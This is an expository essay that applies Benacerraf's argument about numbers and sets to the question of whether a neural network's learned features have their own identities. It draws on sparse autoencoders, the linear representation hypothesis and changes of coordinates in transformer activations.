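# Whether a neural network's learned features have identities of their own or only places among other features: Benacerraf's argument about numbers and sets, applied to interpretability

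## Features, and two ways a thing can be identified

A feature is an item inside a trained neural network that researchers take to stand for some property of the input, such as French text or the word "Monday", or to play a definite part in the network's computation. Features are the main unit of analysis in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers count features, label them, switch them off and look for the same ones in other networks. These practices assume that there is a fact about which feature a given item is. That fact might depend on the item itself or on its relations to other things. Paul Benacerraf raised a similar question about numbers in 1965, when he argued that numbers cannot be sets because equally good reductions of numbers to sets identify the same number with different sets.

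### Vectors, directions and dictionaries

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token. That list is the activation vector. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the vector that runs from layer to layer has a name of its own, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as

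$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives. The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that addition, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. The plus signs matter most. Each component adds its output to what is already there, so the stream at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

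A direction is what remains of a vector when one ignores its length: (1,0) and (5,0) point the same way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The amount of that direction in a given vector then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of it pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. On the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Take a toy network with two numbers per layer and the activation vector (2,3):

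$$(2,3) = 2\times(1,0) + 3\times(0,1)$$

If (1,0) stood for French text and (0,1) for a question, this vector would have a French component and a larger question component. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

The toy network has exactly as many directions as it has numbers. Real networks, on what researchers call the superposition hypothesis, represent far more features than they have dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and a single neuron ends up responding to several unrelated things. A common tool for pulling the overlapping directions apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that engineers train on the activation vectors of the first. It has two halves:

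$$\text{encoder: } z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}) \qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero; in the simplest case $\sigma$ just replaces negative values by zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of $z$ by one column of the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which is a direction with as many numbers as $h$, and adds up the results. All the columns together make up the SAE's dictionary. One entry of the dictionary, with its strength in $z$, is a latent. Training minimises the average of

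$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the active latents, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. Engineers usually fix the length of every column at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity by shrinking the entries of $z$ and stretching the columns to compensate.

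An SAE whose dictionary contains only (1,0) and (0,1) can rebuild (2,3) exactly with strengths 2 and 3, which total 5. If we add a third column, the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can also rebuild the same vector as about 2.83 times the diagonal plus 1 times (0,1). These strengths total only 3.83, so the penalty favours the second description. Real dictionaries allow far more alternative descriptions. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used SAEs with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has numbers, and let 32 latents be active at once.

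A latent is therefore only a candidate feature. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE can reconstruct activation vectors well while computing them differently from the network, and that it may contain features the network lacks. SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds (random starting points) can also learn different dictionaries.

### What the word "feature" covers

Researchers use the word for at least four kinds of thing, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the evidence that interpretability claims need, set side by side:

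- a neuron, meaning one of the numbers in an activation vector;
- a linear direction, which usually cuts across many neurons;
- a dictionary entry, the commonest use at present;
- a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network's computation drawn as a graph, with arrows for the flow of information.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. They define a feature as any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues include meaning in their definition, which requires a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a narrow technical definition, in which a feature is a unit in the SAE's large layer, and leaves its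 relation to human concepts as a question to investigate.

These choices affect how a feature can be identified. A neuron can be identified by its address, such as unit 212 of layer 5, and a direction by its coordinates. A dictionary entry has an address only within a particular SAE. A circuit node has directed connections to other nodes, so defining features as circuit nodes already makes relations part of the definition. An argument that features have no identity of their own could therefore succeed for circuit nodes and fail for neurons.

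All four uses share a further ambiguity. "Feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes something in the input, such as French text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a standard pair of terms from the philosophy of representation. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The ink marks "dog" on a page are a vehicle, and their content is dogs. The marks "chien" are a different vehicle with the same content, so whether the two words are "the same" depends on whether we mean the vehicle or the content. The same is true of two latents that both fire on French text.

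### Intrinsic properties, relations and sameness

A thing has its intrinsic properties because of how it is, and its extrinsic properties because of how it relates to its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) illustrates the contrast with mass and weight. By the usual test, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, any perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties, wherever the duplicate is. If a brick on Earth were duplicated on the Moon, the duplicate would have the brick's mass but not its weight. Being an uncle is also extrinsic, since a duplicate of an uncle might have no nephews or nieces.

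A property can be both relational and intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having longer legs than arms, which consists in a relation between parts of one body, so a duplicate of that body would have it too. The relational properties that matter for features are the ones a thing has through its relations to *other* things.

The test works similarly for features. If we copy a direction, number for number, into a second network with different weights, its first coordinate will still be twice as large as its second, if that was true of the original. But the copy may no longer raise the probability of French words, because that effect depended on what the later layers did with the direction. The effect is therefore relational. The ratio of the coordinates seems intrinsic, but this is open to doubt because the ratio may depend on the choice of axes. Philosophers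 dispute even standard examples of intrinsic properties for similar reasons. An object's shape, for instance, may depend on the curvature of the space around it.

"Same" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity distinguishes qualitative identity, or sharing properties, from numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. Two new copies of a paperback are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. When researchers report one feature in two networks, there are two vehicles, so they must be claiming that the vehicles are alike in some relevant respect.

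An identity condition is a rule for the respect in which $x$ and $y$ must match to be the same thing of a given kind. Williamson (1998), in *Identity*, gives the example that parallel lines have identical directions. We can use this rule to tell that two parallel streets run in the same direction without having any view on what directions are made of.

Interpretability researchers also choose identity conditions, often without using the term. To follow features through the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs at seven points in training. They matched latents from one point to the next by how well their activations correlated over 20,000 token positions, ignoring the latents' directions and accepting a pair only if the correlation reached 0.5. For the roughly fifty longest-lived latents in each model, the firing pattern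 at step 1,000 of 143,000 was already close to the final one, while the decoder columns were still nearly unrelated to their final directions. A rule based on firing would therefore identify one persisting feature where a rule based on direction would identify two. Some of the early agreement in firing comes from selection, since the researchers picked these latents for stable firing, but the two rules still disagree, and nothing in the networks determines which is right.

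### Three answers instead of two

What makes a feature the one it is? There are three places to look.

1. **In the feature itself:** its coordinates, its direction, or whatever else a duplicate would keep.
2. **In its relations to other features:** which ones it resembles, excludes, activates or suppresses.
3. **In its relations to things outside the network:** the texts that activate it, the outputs it promotes, the things in the world that those texts are about.

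The question usually offers two options, intrinsic or relational, but the relational option covers two quite different views. A passenger at an underground station that has lost its nameplate might recognise it by its tiles, by its place on the line, or by the cathedral at the top of the stairs. The place on the line and the cathedral are both relational, but they don't always identify the station equally well. On an unlabelled line, "third stop from the end" fits two stations, only one of which is beneath the cathedral.

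Similarly, even if no intrinsic property settles which feature an item is, its relation to French text might, and French text is not another feature. So the lack of such a property would not show that the item is only a position among other features, which is what structuralism, the view that numbers are nothing more than positions in a structure, would suggest by analogy. When Williams and colleagues ask what determines a vehicle's content, they list its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles as separate candidates.

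The two kinds of relation are easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues defend a structuralist reading of their own subject, on which researchers can recover relations and invariants but not a privileged set of underlying entities. This resembles the second answer, but their account of structure also includes much of the third. They explain structure in terms of affordances, the changes an analyst can observe or bring about by manipulating the system, and these tie a latent dimension to observations and interventions.

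### Culcu's study of the question

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, uses a table to match debates in structuralist philosophy with debates in machine learning. The table pairs the question of how objects are individuated within structures with this one: "How should learned features be interpreted—intrinsically or relationally?"

Culcu's study addresses the broader question of which structuralist positions machine learning researchers adopt without saying so. Culcu searched four databases for work published from 2005 to 2025, found 27 papers that met the basic criteria, cut these to ten and then to five, and used a decision tree to classify the five. The classification depends first on whether a paper treats neurons, features and other components as having independent existence or as mere nodes, then on whether it treats structure as discovered or imposed, and,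 if discovered, as empirical or mathematical.

| Position | What it holds | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Structural idealism | Structures are human constructs, imposed in order to organise and predict | 3 |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | Structures exist as abstract mathematical objects; entities exist too, but structural position defines them | 1 |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structures exist; entities are mere nodes | 1 |
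| Structural realism | Structures exist independently in nature, and science discovers them | 0 |

This is thin evidence about features. One person coded all the papers alone and chose them partly because they were readable without specialist knowledge. Culcu acknowledges both limits and rules out statistical inference. The five papers cover the concept of interpretability, a survey of interpretability methods, machine learning and scientific realism, reasoning over ontologies, and explainable reinforcement learning. None is a mechanistic study of features. The coding scheme also doesn't address the question in the table. Its first test, about independent existence, comes closest, but a thing can exist independently and still be described by its relations, as an uncle is. None of the four positions is the view that an entity is what it is because of its own nature, or because of its ties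 to inputs and outputs.

The zero for structural realism probably reflects the sample more than the field. Williams and colleagues quote Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability, which describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features", and a later survey that refers to "carving neural networks at their joints". Both phrases imply that a network has one correct set of parts, which researchers could find or miss. Barez and colleagues still list it as an open question whether we should expect a unique mechanistic description.

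## Benacerraf's argument that numbers are not sets

Logicists hold that arithmetic is part of logic, and many of them have counted set theory as logic. If they are right, numbers are sets, and somebody should be able to say which set the number 3 is. In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Benacerraf argued that nobody can, because infinitely many different sets would serve equally well.

### Ernie and Johnny

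A set is a collection that we treat as a single thing. Its members can be anything, including other sets, and two sets are the same exactly when they have the same members. The empty set, written ∅, has no members. The set {∅} has one member, ∅, so it isn't empty, just as a box containing an empty box isn't empty. We can build infinitely many sets from ∅ alone by repeatedly forming new sets from the ones we already have.

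Ernie and Johnny are the sons of "militant logicists", who teach them set theory before they teach them to count. To teach the boys numbers, their fathers only have to point out which familiar sets other people call "1", "2" and "3". Benacerraf leaves out 0 to keep the story simple. For both boys, 1 is {∅}. Ernie learns that the successor of x, the next number after it, is the set that contains x and all the members of x, while Johnny learns that it is the set whose only member is x.

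| Number | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Ernie's numbers are the sets that John von Neumann proposed, and Johnny's are the ones that Ernst Zermelo proposed. Benacerraf swapped the two mathematicians' first names, as Paseau points out in *Reducing Arithmetic to Set Theory* (2009).

The boys prove theorems together until they disagree about whether 3 belongs to 17. Each of Ernie's numbers contains the number before it and all of that number's members. So 3 is a member of 4 and of every later number, including 17, which has seventeen members. For Ernie, one number is less than another exactly when it is a member (and also a proper subset) of the other. Johnny's 17 has only one member, 16, so he denies that 3 belongs to it. When the boys ask people who learned numbers in the ordinary way, they get blank stares.

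### What both boys got right

Neither boy has made a mistake in arithmetic. Both fathers provided everything that Benacerraf says an account of number must include.

- **The laws of arithmetic.** The account must define "1", "number", "successor", addition and multiplication so that the usual laws follow. Both boys can prove that 17 is prime and that 2 + 2 = 4.
- **Counting.** The account must explain how we use numbers to say how many things there are. For both boys, a set has *n* members exactly when we can pair its members one to one with the numbers from 1 to *n*. Johnny counts seventeen marbles by pairing them with his first seventeen sets, and it makes no difference that the last of these has only one member. Ernie has a short cut, since he can pair the marbles with the members of 17 itself.
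- **A computable order.** Given any two numbers, there must be a procedure that finds the larger in a finite number of steps.

The requirement of a computable order rules out some strange candidates. Logicians can give every formula of elementary logic a code number, but no procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it is logically valid. Benacerraf imagines a series that alternates between the code numbers of valid formulas and the remaining numbers, with each group in order of size. The series has a first member and never ends, but no procedure can decide, for every pair of members, which comes first, so nobody could count with it. Benacerraf later dropped the requirement, as Steinhart reports in *Why Numbers are Sets*, but this only lets in more candidates, so it doesn't help the boys settle their dispute.

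### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises, from which two conclusions follow.

1. Ernie's account, Johnny's account and infinitely many others meet every condition on a correct account of number.
2. These accounts identify the number 3 with different sets.
3. The number 3 cannot be two different sets, so at most one of these identifications is true.
4. Nothing in the conditions, or in the way we use number words, favours one account over all the others.
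5. If 3 really were one particular set, there would be some reason to think that it was that set and not another.
6. Therefore 3 is not any particular set.
7. Every set is some particular set, so 3 is not a set at all.

Without premise 5, a logicist could say that Ernie happens to be right and that nobody will ever be able to tell. Benacerraf replies that if the numbers are one series of sets, "there must be arguments to indicate which". He contrasts the boys' dispute with the question whether there is a largest prime *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. A mathematician who can't answer that question still knows that a proof would settle it, but nobody knows what a proof that 3 is {{{∅}}} could look like. We already have all the evidence about numbers, and it fits both boys' accounts.

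Premise 4 needs more support, because two equally good accounts might both be worse than a third. The best-known alternative was Gottlob Frege's, on which 3 is the class of all classes that have three members. There seems to be a reason for this account, since 3 would be what all trios have in common. Benacerraf objects that the reason depends on treating "three" as a predicate of classes, whereas number words behave more like "many" and "all". For example, "five" has to come before the adjectives in "the five lovely little square blue tiles", and the phrase gets worse the further right "five" is moved. He also points out that no consistent theory with the standard apparatus of sets contains a class of all three-membered classes. Frege's account therefore has no better claim to be correct than Ernie's.

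### From "not sets" to "not objects"

In the last part of the paper, Benacerraf draws a stronger conclusion, that numbers are not objects of any kind. He first observes that nothing in the argument depended on sets. Any objects could serve as numbers if we could arrange them in an endless series with a computable order. Only the arrangement matters, and "the whole system performs the job or nothing does". We therefore have no more reason to identify 3 with one object than with any other.

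This covers every object that we could pick out in some way other than as a number. But somebody might hold that 3 is the number 3, an abstract object of its own kind. Rival reductions don't threaten this view, because its defenders don't reduce numbers to anything. To exclude it, Benacerraf needs the premise that the members of any system of objects must have some properties that don't come from their places in the system, so that we could in principle tell them apart without mentioning those places. He then argues that numbers have no such properties, because being 3 consists only in coming after 2, before 4, and so on through the series.

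Both steps are open to doubt. The number 3 seems to have no mass and no location, and neither fact comes from its place between 2 and 4. Some structuralists also reject the premise about objects and treat the positions in a structure as objects. A philosopher can therefore accept the paper's weaker conclusion, that numbers are not sets, and still believe that numbers are objects. Paseau suggests that many philosophers have accepted only the weaker conclusion.

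Benacerraf is tempted by the view that there are only number words, which we use as a kind of yardstick for measuring sets. On this view, asking what each word names is a mistake, like asking what each part of a ruler names. He ends by saying that there are no such things as numbers, but he doesn't conclude that arithmetic is false, since he says there are still at least two primes between 15 and 20.

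Benacerraf writes that a number word gets its individuality from its place in the sequence *and* from the rules for using the sequence in counting. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought it unnecessary to mention counting, since we can count with any endless series of the right shape, but Benacerraf insisted on including it. A number's place in the sequence relates it to other items of the same kind, while counting connects the sequence to things outside it, such as marbles and lions. Including counting doesn't rule out either Ernie's sets or Johnny's, because counting works equally well with both. For features, the corresponding relations are to texts and outputs, and these might rule out more candidates.

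### Identity within a kind

So far the argument has assumed that "3 = {{{∅}}}" is the sort of statement that could be true or false. Benacerraf doubts this. He sorts identity statements about numbers into three types, according to what stands on the right-hand side:

- **another arithmetical expression**, as in "17 = 12 + 5";
- **a description of a number in terms of what it counts**, as in "7 = the number of the dwarfs";
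- **something else altogether**, as in "17 = {{{∅}}}" or "43 = Julius Caesar".

The laws of arithmetic settle statements like "17 = 12 + 5", and an account of counting settles the statement about the number of dwarfs. Neither settles whether 43 is Julius Caesar. Frege thought that an account of number had to settle this too, because he believed that any two names must stand either for the same object or for different ones.

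Benacerraf proposes instead that "x = y" makes sense only if x and y belong to some shared kind that comes with its own tests for sameness. We can ask whether a certain chair is the same piece of furniture as a certain table, because both are furniture and we know how to tell pieces of furniture apart. To find out whether two descriptions pick out the same lamppost, we compare colour, mass, history and position, while for numbers we ask whether each is prime, or greater than 17. No test applies to both lampposts and numbers. Both are entities, but there are no tests for being the same entity.

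Benacerraf treats "43 = Julius Caesar" as senseless, though it may seem more natural to call it plainly false. He argues that we normally know two things are different by knowing a property that one has and the other lacks. We know that 2 is not 3, for example, because 3 is odd and 2 isn't. To know in the same way that 3 is not {{{∅}}}, we would have to know that 3 doesn't have exactly one member, and we don't. He would still accept either verdict, because the search for the right set is pointless whether such identities are senseless or false.

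The proposal is awkward to apply to features because "feature" has several definitions. If a feature is a direction or a subspace, as Joshi and colleagues define it, then "this feature is that direction" identifies things of the same kind, and we can settle it by comparing directions. If "the French feature" means whatever in the network represents French, the statement identifies something we picked out by its content with something we picked out by its geometry. If there is an agreed way of getting from the content to the direction, the statement resembles "7 = the number of the dwarfs"; otherwise it resembles "17 = {{{∅}}}".

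### Explication and discovery

Mathematicians often say that 3 is a certain set, and Benacerraf doesn't object to most of this. He distinguishes between *explicating* 3 by a set and *discovering* which set 3 is. Someone who explicates 3 chooses a set to use as 3 in some theory and shows that it can be used that way. This is legitimate and has a definite standard of success. But any series with the right order meets that standard, so meeting it can't show that the numbers were already those sets.

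Benacerraf also cites a proof by the logician Gaisi Takeuti that a standard theory of sets is reducible, in a strong sense, to a theory of ordinal numbers (numbers that mark positions in an order and continue past the finite ones). Since numbers can also be reduced to sets, if reducibility showed what things really are, numbers would really be sets and sets would really be numbers.

### Is one reduction better than the rest?

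Mathematicians who identify numbers with sets normally use von Neumann's. If they have good reason to, premise 4 is false.

Steinhart lists five advantages of von Neumann's sets and argues that no other series has them all. A simple rule generates each set from the one before. Membership, the basic relation of set theory, serves as "less than". The series is as economical as possible, taking exactly *n* steps from ∅ to reach *n*. If we count from 0, each number is also the set of all smaller numbers, so that 3 = {0, 1, 2}. Finally, the series continues into the infinite, where the first infinite number is the set of all the finite ones. Johnny's rule gives no such continuation, since it makes each number out of the one immediately before it, and no finite number comes immediately before the first infinite one.

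Steinhart also offers a proof that von Neumann's sets are the only candidates. Suppose that some series of objects is the numbers. To count with it we need, for each number $n$, the set of numbers smaller than $n$, which we can call $n^*$. These sets form a series of their own:

$$0^* = \varnothing, \quad 1^* = \{0\}, \quad 2^* = \{0, 1\}, \quad 3^* = \{0, 1, 2\}$$

This new series also meets the conditions for being the numbers. Steinhart holds that whatever meets the conditions *is* the numbers, so the two series must be the same, and $n = n^*$ for every $n$. It follows that 0 is ∅, 1 is {∅} and 2 is {∅, {∅}}, which are von Neumann's sets. Johnny's series does not satisfy $n = n^*$, because his 2 is {{∅}} while his $2^*$ is {∅, {∅}}.

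The weak point in Steinhart's proof is the claim that whatever meets the conditions is the numbers. Johnny's series obeys the laws of arithmetic and works for counting. When we start from it, Steinhart's reasoning ends in a contradiction, and he infers that Johnny's sets were never suitable. We could equally infer that meeting the conditions is not enough to make something the numbers, which is what Benacerraf inferred from a very similar contradiction. Using a set to count also doesn't make it a number. A theatre might keep a list, for each seat, of the seats in front of it, but the seats would not be lists. *In Defense of Benacerraf's Multiple-Reductions Argument* (Ginammi 2019) also rejects Steinhart's proof.

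The five advantages are real, but they may only show that von Neumann's sets are the better tool. Arabic numerals are much better than Roman ones for long multiplication, and nobody concludes that the number seventeen is "17" and not "XVII". Lamberov (2021) raises a related objection to Steinhart in *Benacerraf and Set-Theoretic Reductionist Realism*, arguing that the advantages matter for arithmetic inside set theory, but that it is unclear whether they matter for ordinary arithmetic, where nobody asks for the set of all subsets of a number.

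Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, try to answer this kind of objection. They defend von Neumann's sets on four grounds: mathematical practice, explanatory power, simplicity of definition and strength as a foundation. They argue that these advantages have a basis in the concept of number itself, which would make them reasons to identify numbers with von Neumann's sets as well as reasons to use those sets as a tool. The dispute therefore depends on whether Benacerraf's list of conditions was complete. If our concept of number requires the series to extend to infinite numbers, for example, then Johnny's account lacks something it should have. But a child who can count and multiply without ever having heard of infinite numbers seems to have the whole concept of 3, so this example, at least, does not break the tie.

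### Arbitrary choices and hidden truths

Paseau accepts that the reductions are tied but denies that this matters. Paseau argues that reducing arithmetic to set theory leaves us with fewer kinds of things to believe in, fewer basic terms and fewer axioms. If several reductions bring the same benefits, we should pick one arbitrarily. Buridan's ass, equally hungry and thirsty, stands midway between hay and water and dies because it has no reason to prefer either, even though it has a reason to choose one of them. Paseau notes that each reduction captures the whole of arithmetic, so the problem comes from "double success, not double failure".

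The philosopher Hartry Field objected that a choice we make today can't determine what Euler and Gauss meant. If they weren't referring to our chosen sets, and there are no other numbers for them to refer to, then hardly anything they said about numbers was true. Paseau replies that people often refer to things without knowing what those things are. When the ancient Greeks spoke about the Sun, they were speaking about a star made of hydrogen and helium. Most users of number words want to say true things and to mean what other people mean, so a reductionist can interpret Gauss as talking about whichever sets she prefers, such as Zermelo's.

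The comparison with the Sun is weaker than it looks, because astronomers had evidence for hydrogen and helium that would have counted against a Sun made of iron, while the reductionist can only choose arbitrarily. So Paseau gives good grounds for using one reduction and speaking as though it were true, but he doesn't show that there was anything to discover, which for Benacerraf was the whole question. In a later passage that Paseau quotes, Benacerraf describes the main task of philosophy here as "hermeneutic", meaning that it should interpret what people already say about numbers.

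By 1996 Benacerraf himself had doubts about the argument, and Lamberov discusses three. One is that Ernie and Johnny could both be wrong because the numbers are some other sets, perhaps Frege's classes. Another is that a believer in sets can reject premise 5, since the lack of a proof that one reduction is correct doesn't show that none is. The last is that the argument doesn't work against someone like Quine, who replaces numbers with sets without claiming to have found out what numbers were all along.

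Lamberov thinks that each doubt needs further support. Frege's classes are too large to exist in the standard theory of sets. Even if that theory is the best foundation for mathematics, as Quine's approach requires, it is compatible with infinitely many reductions. And belief in a correct reduction that no argument could ever support is, he writes, no better than belief in ghosts. This last reply is a little hasty, because there are many truths that nobody can now discover, such as whether Julius Caesar had an odd or an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon. But we know that a count would have settled that question. Premise 5 is most plausible where, as with whether 3 is {{{∅}}}, we can't describe anything that would have settled the question.

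Mathematicians don't seem to need to know which sets numbers are. Burgess, in *Putting Structuralism in Its Place*, gives the example of the real numbers, which some textbooks build from infinite sequences of fractions and others from cuts that divide the fractions into a lower and an upper part. Once students have proved the basic properties of the real numbers, they can forget which construction they learned. Two specialists in analysis can start working together without comparing definitions of "real number", whereas two algebraists need to compare definitions of "ring" because those definitions differ in ways that affect their theorems.

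Burgess calls this attitude "indifference to identification" and explains it with a proposal he credits to Richard Pettigrew and Stewart Shapiro. There are two square roots of −1, and mathematicians in effect say "let *i* be one of them", though nothing determines which. In the same way, they say "let the real numbers be some system with these properties". Asking whether real numbers are sequences or cuts is then like asking how much Bossie weighs after being told "let Bossie be one of the cows in the barn".

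This supports the view that there is no fact about which set a number is, without Benacerraf's further claim that numbers are not objects. But it depends on what mathematicians now care about. Burgess points out that leading mathematicians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries did say what the square root of two is, namely the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. Interpretability researchers who hope to find a network's "true" features also care about the answer, so the same defence isn't available for features.

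### The argument as a general schema

The argument can be stated without numbers and sets. Suppose we want to identify items of one kind with objects of another.

1. **Rival assignments.** There are at least two ways of assigning an object to each item.
2. **All conditions met.** Each assignment meets every condition that a correct one must meet.
3. **Different objects.** The assignments give at least one item different objects.
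4. **No further reason.** Nothing else favours one assignment over all the others.

If we also assume that a true identification must have reasons behind it, then the item is not identical with any particular object of that kind. This argument applies naturally to neural networks in two ways.

| | Numbers | Features as coordinates | Concepts as dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Numbers | Features at one layer | Concepts that the network represents |
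| Objects | Sets | Lists of coordinates | Entries in an SAE's dictionary |
| Rivals | Ernie's and Johnny's accounts | Two coordinate systems for one network | Two SAEs trained on one network from different seeds |
| Conditions | Arithmetic, counting, computable order | The network computes the same function | Good reconstruction from few active latents |
| Sample dispute | Does 3 belong to 17? | Is the French feature (1,0) or (0,1)? | Which entry is the French feature? |

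The coordinate version is the closer parallel to Benacerraf's argument. In the toy network with two numbers per layer, (1,0) stood for French text. If an engineer swaps the two coordinates and rearranges the weights to match, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the French direction becomes (0,1). The dictionary version is less secure because SAEs reconstruct activation vectors only approximately, one may do it better than another, and researchers have not agreed on a complete list of conditions a dictionary must meet. Benacerraf and the defenders of von Neumann's sets disagreed about whether the advantages of one account show that it correctly identifies the numbers, and the same question arises for dictionaries. A sparser dictionary may be a better tool, but its sparsity is a reason to think it correctly identifies the features only if being sparse is part of what it is to be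 a feature.

In both versions, the conclusion parallels Benacerraf's claim that numbers are not sets, which is weaker than his claim that numbers are not objects. Even if a feature is not any particular list of coordinates, it might still have properties that don't depend on its place among other features. Ruling this out would require a counterpart of Benacerraf's extra premise and an argument that features have no such properties.

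If every step of the argument holds except the demand for reasons, three verdicts are possible. The first is that there is a *hidden fact*, meaning that one assignment is correct although nobody has shown which. This is easier to believe about networks than about numbers, because researchers with access to a network can read every weight and run new experiments, one of which might show which assignment is correct. The second is that there is *no fact*, in which case "this entry is the French feature" is an explication, and we are free to choose another entry if it suits us better. The third is that there is a *fact about structure only*. The claims on which all the rivals agree would then be true of the network itself, as "17 is prime" is true for both boys, while a claim that holds under only one assignment would be like "3 belongs to 17", which is true for only one of them.

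## What a feature has on its own: coordinates, directions and changes of basis

Suppose one direction in a network's residual stream represents French text. If this feature has an identity of its own, something about it must make it the French feature whatever surrounds it. This could be the memory that stores it, its list of coordinates, its length, or its direction. We can run a transplant test on each candidate by copying it into another network, changing nothing else there, and checking whether it is still the French feature. To count as the French feature, French text should produce it, and adding it should make French words more likely.

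If the copy neither stands for anything nor does anything in its new network, it isn't a feature there, so it can't still be the French feature.

### Copying the numbers

Physical memory is the easiest candidate to rule out as the source of a feature's identity. The same model may run on thousands of machines, and the memory cells that hold the activation vector for a French word may hold one for a German word a moment later. If a feature's identity depended on those cells, moving the model to a new server would replace all its features.

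Coordinates look more promising, but Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, ran something close to the transplant test on them. Sweeney started with an adapter, a small set of trained changes to the weights, that let the open language model Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of sentences with 94.5% accuracy. Sweeney made a twin of the model by renumbering the coordinates of the residual stream, flipping some of their signs and adjusting every weight so that the outputs stayed the same. When the adapter was renumbered and sign-flipped to match, it scored 94.4% in the twin. When it was only renumbered, it scored 52.3%, no better than the model without an adapter.

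Sweeney also moved steering vectors, which engineers add to the stream to push a model towards some behaviour. The vectors had the same effects in the twin when converted correctly, although their ten largest coordinates were in entirely different positions. So the same effect can require a different list of numbers in a network that computes exactly the same function.

### Why coordinates fail

A later layer reads the stream by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding up the results. If the state is (3,4) and the reading weights are (1,2), the layer gets

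$$3\times 1 + 4\times 2 = 11$$

Now rotate both lists by 90 degrees, which turns $(x,y)$ into $(-y,x)$. The state becomes (−4,3), the weights become (−2,1), and the layer gets

$$(-4)\times(-2) + 3\times 1 = 11$$

If we also rotate whatever earlier components write into the stream, the rest of the computation stays the same. But every coordinate changes, and so does the ratio between the coordinates, so that ratio is not intrinsic to the direction.

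The same trick works for any change of coordinates that we can reverse. Write the change as an invertible matrix $A$, so that the state $h$ becomes $Ah$. If the reading weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$, then

$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top (Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}A\,h = w^\top h$$

For a rotation, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, which is why the state and the weights turned together. For a stretch, the two matrices differ. If we double the first coordinate of every state, (3,4) becomes (6,4). To keep the result at 11, we have to halve the first weight, which turns (1,2) into (0.5,2).

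Stretching also changes the angles between directions. Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between (1,0) and (1,1) is 0.71. After the stretch, these directions become (2,0) and (2,1), and the cosine rises to 0.89. If (1,0) stood for French text and (1,1) for questions, the two features would seem more alike, although the network would use each one as it did before. Describing features by their relations instead of their coordinates is therefore not enough, since some of those relations also depend on the coordinates.

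Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers. Cain applied an invertible change to the last hidden layer and reversed it in the classifier that takes that layer as input. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between the hidden vectors of two images changed by an average of 0.13 in a network that recognises handwritten digits and 0.05 in one trained on small photographs. In both networks, the change replaced between one and two of each image's ten nearest neighbours. Cain compared the vectors of whole images, but the algebra is the same for feature directions.

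A researcher can respond by choosing a geometry. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines angles so that any two distinct basic features are perpendicular. This may be convenient, but the features are then perpendicular by definition, so their perpendicularity can't count as a discovery about the network.

Stretching also shows that "the French direction" can mean either a vector to add to the stream or a set of weights that measures how French the current text is. Programmers store both as lists of the same length, but the two change differently, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. When we double the first coordinate, the vector (1,1) becomes (2,1), while the weights (1,1) become (0.5,1), so the two lists no longer match. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting one kind of list into the other works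 under every invertible change of coordinates, unless we first choose how to measure lengths and angles.

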